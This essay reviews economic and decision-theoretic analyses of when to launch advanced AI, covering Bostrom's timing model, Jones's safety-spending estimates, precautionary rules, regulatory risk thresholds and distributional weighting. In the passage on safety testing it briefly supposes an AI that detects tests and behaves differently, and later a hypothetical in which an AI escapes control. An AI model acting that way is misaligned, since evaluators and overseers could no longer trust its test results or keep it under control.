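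When developers can run safety tests, a flexible launch date is better than a fixed one. Bostrom imagines a planner who is initially unsure whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Developers test the system each time research has cut its risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment. With AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Expected welfare rises in both because the planner launches sooner after good results and later after bad ones. The gain would be smaller if the AI could detect the tests.

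### Objections to a short wait

The assumption critics attack most is that only people alive today count. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it especially surprising from Bostrom, who helped found the school of thought that gives great weight to future generations. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, adds that even living people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider this person-affecting view correct all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and worth working out separately. He left effects on future generations for later work. He also says the 97% cutoff shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

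That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but the omission changes the answer greatly. Another commenter asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Bostrom cites a model by Damon Binder that compares the risk from AI with the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. If those dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the wait is about 29 years.

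Bostrom concedes that he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. Some commenters doubt that everyone would get the treatment, and others point out that ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that such a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait, but he thinks progress has been slow so far and gives no probability for one. A smaller gain would also lengthen the wait. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, his formula would give a wait of 11 years instead of eight months.

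A less obvious problem is the death rate in Bostrom's model. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives people an average of 40 more years, but it keeps the risk constant, when most people alive today will die in old age. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. With realistic death rates that rise slowly as today's population ages, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

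The next table starts each time from a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 8 months | 19% |
| Basic model with 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | None | 20% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra years | 1.1 years | 18% |
| Basic model with realistic death rates | About 10 years | About 7% |
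| Basic model, life expectancy rises only to 60 | 11 years | 6% |
| People give up 10% of life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 29 years | 1% |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This holds for the refinements he chose, but any one of three fairly mild changes lengthens the best delay to about a decade.

Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, but accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by pointing out that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. But the analogy fails because surgery endangers only the patient who chose it, while a failed launch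 would also kill everyone who had refused. There is also no single patient, since Bostrom finds that the old and the sick gain from an early launch and the young and healthy from a later one.

### How a pause could go wrong

In a model, a planner picks the date, but in reality someone would have to impose a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when one would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be dangerously sudden when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

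He prefers that the leading developer use its lead for extra safety work. This requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy or militarisation. An international ban leaves fewer ways around it, which also makes it the hardest to end.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that most items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses. The reader said a successful pause would cover chips and algorithms, and would last until there was wide agreement that it was safe to continue. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely governments are to achieve such a pause. Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to the items on his list, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

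### Learning before committing

Bostrom mostly treats the launch as a single event, but firms and public services usually adopt a technology gradually and can learn from the early cases. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

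A slow start is worthwhile because the harm may be irreversible. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case using it everywhere does irreversible damage of 1,000. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Now suppose a trial in one low-risk industry would reveal the danger. The delay reduces the benefits to 90, and the trial does damage of 50 if the technology is dangerous. Trying it first is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 50 = 76. But if people could reverse full adoption as soon as harm appeared and limit the damage to 50, adopting it everywhere at once would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than the trial is worth.

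Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it is growing faster, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. With faster growth, more of the benefits lie in the future, so an early delay loses a smaller share of them, while a mistake does more damage. The assumption that damage grows with productivity fits powerful AI fairly well because, as they note, both misuse and existential risk would do more damage with more capable systems.

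Firms left to themselves will adopt AI too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. A tax at the same rate in every industry helps but is usually not enough, because the damage differs between industries. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, combining a tax with limits on particular uses may work best.

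Economists who study innovation usually worry that society adopts new technology too slowly, as Gans (2024) points out. That worry can still apply to a technology that may be harmful if people learn about the harms mainly by using it, because halting all use also halts the learning. A hospital trial can reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but not much about a danger that appears only in more capable systems. And if the first failure kills everyone, no one can learn from it. Gradual adoption is therefore a better way to deal with ordinary misuse and errors than with loss of control.

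Houlden considers pauses using Jones's first model, in which the planner runs an AI for as long as worthwhile. The AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the economy grows at 2% during a pause. In most of the cases he tried, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% reduced welfare. A pause helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. Gains reached 3.3% of the future's discounted value, while losses were around 0.4%.

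He then let the planner choose the length of the pause. In the original version of his fourth table, the best choice was a long pause in a few cases, including one of 13 years that lowered the yearly risk to 0.27%, and no pause in the others. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind this table had mistakenly searched for the best pause only near its starting point. When a short pause does harm, such a search can settle on no pause and miss a much longer one that would do good. His corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original table had none, so that table is not reliable evidence against pausing.

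Houlden's planner knows from the start how dangerous the AI is, so a pause can make the AI safer but can't reveal anything new. Houlden points out that uncertainty would be another reason to wait, and cites Acemoglu and Lensman's work on learning. He also warns that a pause won't reduce the risk unless people invest in safety while it lasts.

### What safety is worth in dollars

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year if spread over 20 years, without giving any weight to future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

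The $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs each American about $900. If we value a life at $10 million, that is worth spending if it cuts everyone's risk of death by at least 0.009 percentage points, or about a hundredth of a 1% risk.

Nobody knows whether spending on safety would reduce the risk from AI, so Jones's August 2025 slides report 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The simulations vary the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending can remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averages 8% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. If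 the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 21% of GDP, and the best amount is zero in only 13% of the simulations.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on safety depends heavily on how effective the spending is. His central case assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Spending is worthwhile in his formula if a score combining its effectiveness and value is above 1. The score is about 3 in the central case, but if spending is only a fifth as effective, the score drops to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero.

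Even the central case is hard to reconcile with the $10 million figure. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is about $90,000 a person. Spending is still worthwhile under the formula in the slides because ten years of payments reduce the risk but only one year's payment is subtracted from consumption. If all ten payments are subtracted and the other central values stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median in a survey of experts that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

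The recommendation to spend at least 1% of GDP is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Jones claims more modestly that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That is about $300 per American, which is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. AI safety has had little funding, so there may still be cheap ways to do that. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) is less hopeful, because many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse.

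Jones raises several options, including slowing down while investing in safety research, concentrating on narrower AI for uses such as medicine, and taxing AI chips to pay for the research. Effective safety spending can also shorten the wait before launch. In Bostrom's basic model with a 50% starting risk, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year reduces the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%.

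## Precaution and limits on risk when probabilities are unknown

How much a government should spend on AI safety depends heavily on whether the risk of extinction is closer to 1% or 5%, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of five. Decision theorists and safety regulators have long dealt with choices like this. Some of their rules use no probabilities, while others set a limit on risk before anyone builds or launches the technology.

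### How far apart the estimates are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, conducted with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. Here, experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts answered once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming that governments and organisations take cost-effective ones.

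The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new measures | 95% confidence interval | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
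| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, every risk still had at least a 5% chance. Environmental harm and unemployment stayed above 10%, as did three of the risks in the table.

The top level covers a wide range of harm, so these figures don't measure the chance of extinction, or even of one well-defined disaster. An expert who expected $100 billion of damage, the financial cutoff, and one who expected a million deaths would both have put their points in that level. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the cutoff. Other researchers use different thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

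Adding the percentages would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 estimates referred to the same disaster, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

The confidence intervals also make the panel look more united than it was, because they describe uncertainty about the average and not the spread of opinion. If half a panel says 1% and half says 40%, the average is 20.5%, though no member gave a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts mostly agreed on the typical level of harm and disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for disasters that kill about 800 million people. This difference in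 definition explains part of the gap, and self-selection may explain more, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

### Disasters that nobody has listed

A survey can only cover risks that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events is prone to what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

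Their remedy is to pair written scenarios with the methods of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be. They base this on an exercise that a US terrorism insurance programme gives to insurers. It describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets insurers estimate the damage to property, the lost business and workers' medical bills.

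For AI, one team would write a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and cost, revising their estimates as real incidents happened. The first team would then combine the results, publish them and write the next scenario. Suppose the underwriters give one scenario a 1-in-100 yearly chance and a cost of $50 billion, and another a 1-in-1,000 chance and a cost of $2 trillion. The expected yearly loss is $0.5 billion from the first and $2 billion from the second. Until someone wrote the second scenario, the official estimate would leave out four-fifths of the $2.5 billion total.

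Carpenter and colleagues find that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. One good reason is that a vivid story feels more likely than it is. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, and a story with five steps that each have an even chance has only about a 3% chance of coming true. The method can therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. The underwriting is its weak point because insurers have decades of claims data for fires and floods but almost none for AI catastrophes. The method also can't show how many possible disasters nobody has imagined.

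### Choosing without a probability

Suppose society can proceed with, delay or stop a powerful AI system, and nobody knows whether the system is safe or dangerous. Delaying loses some of the benefit but gives people time to find most of the problems. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the option that would have been best, given whether the system was safe or dangerous.

| Option | Safe world | Dangerous world | Worst case | Largest regret |
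|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
| Delay | 80 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is to stop. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is to delay. An optimist who looked only at each option's best case would proceed.

Calculating an expected value requires a probability. If p is the chance that the world is dangerous, proceeding is worth 100 − 400p, delaying is worth 80 − 130p and stopping is worth 0. Proceeding is best when p is below about 7%, delaying when p is between about 7% and about 62%, and stopping when p is higher.

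A planner who uses expected value may therefore not need an exact probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls uncertainty "bounded" when people know only a range for the probability. If p is between 10% and 50%, delay is best throughout the range, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If p is between 2% and 30%, the planner can rule out stopping but cannot choose between delaying and proceeding. The Delphi panel's 21.5% would favour delay and the tournaments' 0.35% would favour proceeding, although neither figure measures exactly the danger in the table.

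Some people treat all possibilities as equally likely when they know nothing about them. With two worlds, p is then 50% and delay has the highest expected value, at 15. But suppose the planner splits the dangerous world into one where criminals misuse the AI and one where it escapes control, with the same payoffs in both. Each of the three worlds now has a probability of one-third, so the chance of danger rises to two-thirds and stopping has the highest expected value. The planner has only relabelled the possibilities, without learning anything about them. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no grounds for thinking them equal.

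Minimax regret has a similar flaw, since adding an option that nobody using the rule would choose can change the result. One example is a reckless crash programme worth 450 in the safe world and −1,000 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 1,000, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best available outcome in the safe world to 450, so the largest regret becomes 370 for delay, 450 for stopping and 350 for proceeding. Proceeding is now the choice under the rule because its largest regret is the smallest.

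Another approach is to look for an option that does tolerably well in every plausible future. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to test options against many futures and several measures of success. For any p up to 50% in the table, delay is at most 20 points below the best option, while proceeding falls as much as 115 below and stopping as much as 100. That is a good argument for delay if people can't agree on p, but it still depends on the payoffs and on the range of p someone chooses. Ziosi and colleagues also say such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

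### When the worst case should decide

The *precautionary principle* is roughly the idea that society should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal partly to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered damage they could have avoided. The weak form is only the claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, which few people would dispute. The strong form forbids an activity that might cause disaster until someone shows that it is safe.

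The usual objection to the strong form is that it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose there is also a world in which the AI is safe and a pandemic arrives that only the AI could stop. In that world, proceeding is worth 100, delaying −100 and stopping −300. A rule against any option that could lose 50 or more would then forbid all three. People who fear AI and people who fear disease can both cite the principle to support opposite policies.

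This objection does not defeat maximin, which compares worst cases instead of banning them. With the pandemic world included, the maximin choice is to delay. But maximin ignores how much people give up to avoid the worst case. In the original table, the maximin choice would still be to stop even if proceeding were worth a million in the safe world.

John Rawls accepted maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a narrower precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. This keeps people from blocking a technology by inventing a threat, but it requires a rough judgement of probability.

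Powerful AI fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, since reliable probabilities are missing and extinction is unacceptable. The condition that people care little about the gains they forgo is much harder to meet, because most people care about cures for major diseases. If ordinary research or narrower AI would produce most of those cures anyway, society gives up less by being cautious and the condition comes closer to holding. The dispute over the baseline therefore matters here too, even without probabilities.

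In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the maximin rule terrible for regulation in general but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first two, ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports eliminating the worst case, because it is either very bad and fairly likely or unlikely but bad enough to outweigh the cost of eliminating it. In the third, extreme outcomes are unusually probable (fat tails), and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities at all. He worries about the downsides of precaution in these last two situations, especially when a technology might bring what he calls "miracles".

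His 2024 article reduces this to two questions that a regulator can often answer without probabilities: how much worse is the worst case than the alternatives, and what would society lose by avoiding it? If a ban avoids a possible loss of $10 million but gives up a possible gain of $2 billion a year, the regulator should reject the ban. If two options have similar benefits and one might kill everyone, the regulator should choose the other. AI falls between these examples because its possible harms and benefits are both large.

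Sunstein also warns that a society that spends all it can to eliminate one potential catastrophe with an unknown probability may have nothing left for others, or for a smaller but serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Some economists reject this discussion because they think people always have probabilities, whether or not they admit it. For example, anyone who chooses to proceed in the original table is acting as if p were below 7%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this doesn't make the dogs well informed. The economists are right that every choice implies some view of the odds. Working out that view is a useful check, but a probability inferred from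 a choice can't be used to justify it.

### Rare disasters that dominate the average

A planner who uses expected value has to decide which unlikely outcomes to include. The planner can ignore the largest disasters if the probability of a disaster falls quickly enough as its size increases, which is called a *thin tail*. In a *fat tail*, the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, so the largest disasters can account for most of the expected harm.

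Suppose an accident that kills 1,000 people has a 1-in-100 chance each year, which is 10 expected deaths a year. If every extra 1,000 deaths halves the chance, an accident that kills 10,000 adds only 0.2 expected deaths, and one that kills 100,000 is practically impossible. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident five times less likely. Expected deaths then double with each increase, reaching 20 for accidents that kill 10,000 and 640 for those that kill a billion. The billion-death accidents have a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.6 million, so an analyst who dismissed anything rarer than one in a million would miss about half the total expected deaths.

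Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that not knowing how widely losses vary tends to raise the estimated probability of extreme ones. Suppose losses follow a bell curve centered on zero, and analysts think its standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a loss above 6 is about one in a billion in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so overall it is 1.1%. If they used the average standard deviation of 2, they would get 0.13%, about an eighth of the correct figure. More data would narrow the possibilities, but extreme events are by definition too rare for analysts ever to learn much about them from experience.

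Weitzman used this to derive what he called the dismal theorem. If the tail is fat and nothing limits how bad the losses can be, the expected benefit of saving a little more for the future becomes infinite and ordinary cost–benefit analysis stops working. The economist William Nordhaus stresses that this happens only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by capping the loss using something like the value of a statistical life, applied to the end of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that value and on how much of the tail the analyst includes. His illustration gave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he described as extremely crude.

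In Jones's models of AI, the loss from extinction is limited to the value of each person's remaining life, so fat tails don't make the expected loss infinite. They do make it dangerous to base a decision on the most likely outcome, or to leave out a scenario because it seems remote. A small chance that AI ends most disease could likewise dominate the expected benefits, so fat tails don't automatically favour caution.

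### Limits on risk in aviation and nuclear power

Safety regulators usually set a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, and require companies to stay under it, rather than calculate the best level of risk from scratch. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries do this. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a chance of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that the regulator sets this limit, not the airlines or manufacturers.

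British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator can stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a new filter at a nuclear plant would prevent one death a year on average. If a life is valued at $10 million, an ordinary cost–benefit test supports the filter up to a cost of $10 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit, the operator must install it at any cost up to $30 million a year. Critics call the standard vague and say it makes companies too cautious. It suits AI in one respect, because the operator needs to estimate only how much a measure reduces the risk,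 not the total risk. For example, a company can tell that a cheap lock on its servers is worth having without knowing the overall chance that thieves will steal a model's weights.

The British nuclear limits apply to the risk to one person. Regulators also set limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly chances from 1 in a million (British rules on transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (Swiss rules on tunnels and fixed installations). Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have calculated them from costs and benefits. People who borrow a limit for AI can therefore usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

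The Delphi results also look worse under group limits than under individual limits. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the disaster would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 2.5 in a million, near the bottom of the range that British nuclear regulators tolerate. But under the British transport rules, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The panel's estimate is 200 times that probability, for a disaster that would kill 1,000 times as many people. Saeri and colleagues write that such a risk would be intolerable under many frameworks, which is true for group limits but not individual ones.

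### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Aviation regulators can check their risk limits against records of millions of flights. No comparable records exist for AI, so Koessler and colleagues recommend a less direct method, in which a regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out which abilities would push a model past that limit, and the company tests for those abilities.

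Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a model with a certain level of skill would raise each group's chance of success from almost nothing to 1 in 10,000. The added risk is 20 × 0.0001, or 0.2% a year, which is twenty times the limit. The company may release such a model only with safeguards that stop at least 95% of the attempts. Testers can measure the model's skill much more easily than the chance of an attack.

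The method fails if the analysts are wrong about the world outside the model. If 200 groups would try instead of 20, the same rule allows ten times the risk, although the model hasn't changed. Better defences would make the rule too strict. Most developers have adopted capability thresholds without stating the level of risk behind them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. Without a stated level of risk, outsiders can check whether a developer kept to its thresholds, but not whether those thresholds keep the danger low enough.

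A limit should also leave a margin for error, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, users may improve the model after release, and attackers may get around its safeguards. If testers might underestimate a model's ability by a factor of three, the company should act when the measured ability reaches a third of the dangerous level. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such margins, which the EU's code of practice requires.

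They also criticise the way developers measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Some developers compare a new model with the world before such models, while others compare it with their own last model or a competitor's. Suppose each release is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points of risk compared with the models already on sale. After twenty releases, the total could rise by two percentage points even though every company kept to its limit. Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the total allowance among companies, which no single developer can do.

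Adding up different kinds of risk causes similar trouble. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to combine the risk of a cyberattack with the risk of discrimination or lost privacy. If ten risks each had a separate limit of 1%, a model could fall just under every limit and have a total risk close to 10%.

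Setting limits in advance still has a clear advantage, because a company that has spent billions on a model will be tempted to accept whatever risk it finds afterwards. With a limit in place, the company may instead be tempted to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge separate steps on the way to a disaster, so that no one person can easily produce the desired total. They also think that estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that, until the methods improve, they should be only one consideration among several in deciding whether to release a model.

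Some proposed limits allow more risk than they seem to. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives, as an example of wording, a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 65%.

### Why safety limits and break-even risks are so far apart

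Many regulators limit each person's risk of death from an activity to one in a million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would reach that limit. In Jones's model with an off switch, a planner who expects 10% growth accepts a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7%, or about 17,000 times the limit. For a single, permanent decision, his break-even risk is 4.9%. Even if that risk were spread over ten years, it would be about 4,900 times what the limit allows for the same period.

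Nearly all of the 17,000-fold gap comes from the assumed benefit, because the two methods use similar values for a life. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk costs each person $10 a year, so the safety limit is what this arithmetic would give for an activity worth $10 a year to each person exposed to it. Jones's planner accepts a far higher risk because growth of 10% adds $4,000 to each American's yearly consumption, or $160,000 over 40 years, which is enough to pay for a 1.6% risk of death.

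An activity at its break-even risk does no net good, so a sensible regulator aims well below that level. Low limits therefore don't mean that regulators have undervalued nuclear power or aviation. Engineers can usually make a plant or an aircraft much safer at a reasonable cost, and regulators set limits that a well-run company can meet. Society also has other ways to generate electricity, so a single plant provides much less benefit than electricity as a whole. People living near a plant also face many other hazards, and a thousand activities that each carried a yearly risk of one in a million would together give a person a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

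Consent also matters. Neighbours may benefit little from a plant that endangers them, and a limit on individual risk protects them from having to accept large dangers for other people's benefit. Jones's planner adds everyone's gains and losses together, so nobody can object that the benefit went to someone else.

The safety limit can also look stricter than it is when applied to extinction. It was designed for a neighbour of one power station and is a poor guide when the whole world is exposed. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth $80 billion a year, before counting future generations. Yet the ALARP rule in its usual form would not require a developer to spend $1 billion to remove it, because each person's risk is already low enough to count as broadly acceptable.

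For AI, a break-even risk can reasonably serve as an outer limit if it is based on cautious estimates of the benefits. A developer that stays under the limit should still have to reduce the risk further wherever it can at a reasonable cost. Suppose a system passes the break-even test with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Halving that risk for a year is worth $50,000 to each person whose life we value at $10 million, so very few safety measures would be too expensive to require.

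## Weighing who gains and who pays

An expected-welfare calculation or a cost–benefit total adds up gains and losses without recording who has them. If an AI company earns an extra $10 billion while a million workers lose $5,000 each, the total is a gain of $5 billion. The company could pay every worker $6,000, keep $4 billion and leave everyone better off. A change passes what economists call the *compensation test* if the winners could repay the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require the winners to pay, and usually nobody makes them. It can also be hard to know whom to pay. A worker whose job disappears can point to a loss, but a graduate whom no firm hired can't show that AI was the reason.

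### Giving more weight to poorer people

Suppose an AI service brings $100 a year to someone who consumes $200,000 a year, and costs $40 a year to someone who consumes $25,000. In plain dollars, the net benefit is $60 a year, so the service passes a cost-benefit test.

*Distributional weights* multiply each person's gains and losses by a number that is higher for poorer people. If the weights are inversely proportional to consumption and the richer person's weight is 1, the poorer person's is 200,000 ÷ 25,000 = 8. The $40 loss then counts as $320, which exceeds the gain by $220, so the change fails. These weights match a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, at which a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With a coefficient of 2, the poorer person's weight is 64 and the loss counts as $2,560. The change passes only if the coefficient is below about 0.44,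 which is lower than any value in Jones's tables.

A dollar usually does more for a poor person, and that alone justifies some weighting. *Priority to the worse off* is the further view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Bostrom illustrates the difference in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. That person might benefit as much from $100 as a poor person would, but someone who gives priority to the worse off would still prefer that the poor person get it. Anyone who accepts both reasons should use a weight above 8 in the example.

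The main objection to weights is that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor than blocking useful projects. In the example, the richer person could pay the poorer one $60, which would leave the richer person $40 better off and the poorer one $20 better off. The richer person could still cover the poorer one's loss and come out ahead as long as administration used up less than 60% of the payment. This is a good argument for arranging the payment, but it gives little reason to ignore the loss when nobody intends to pay.

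### Who would accept the gamble

Concern for the poor can favour taking more risk. Jones points out that people with low consumption would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them than to rich people, who also have more to lose. The table uses his off-switch model, with growth of 10% a year, to show the highest yearly risk of extinction at which the two people above and an average American would each want to start running the AI.

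| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Consumes $25,000 | Consumes $40,000 (average) | Consumes $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

With a coefficient of 2, the poorer person accepts ten times as much risk as the richer one. But the table assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the poorer person's consumption grew at only 1% a year, their limit would also be 0.3%, and if none of the growth reached them, they would accept no risk. A developer who cites the world's poor as a reason to hurry therefore needs to show that the gains will reach them.

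Bostrom similarly finds that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay before launching superintelligence, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose, and the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

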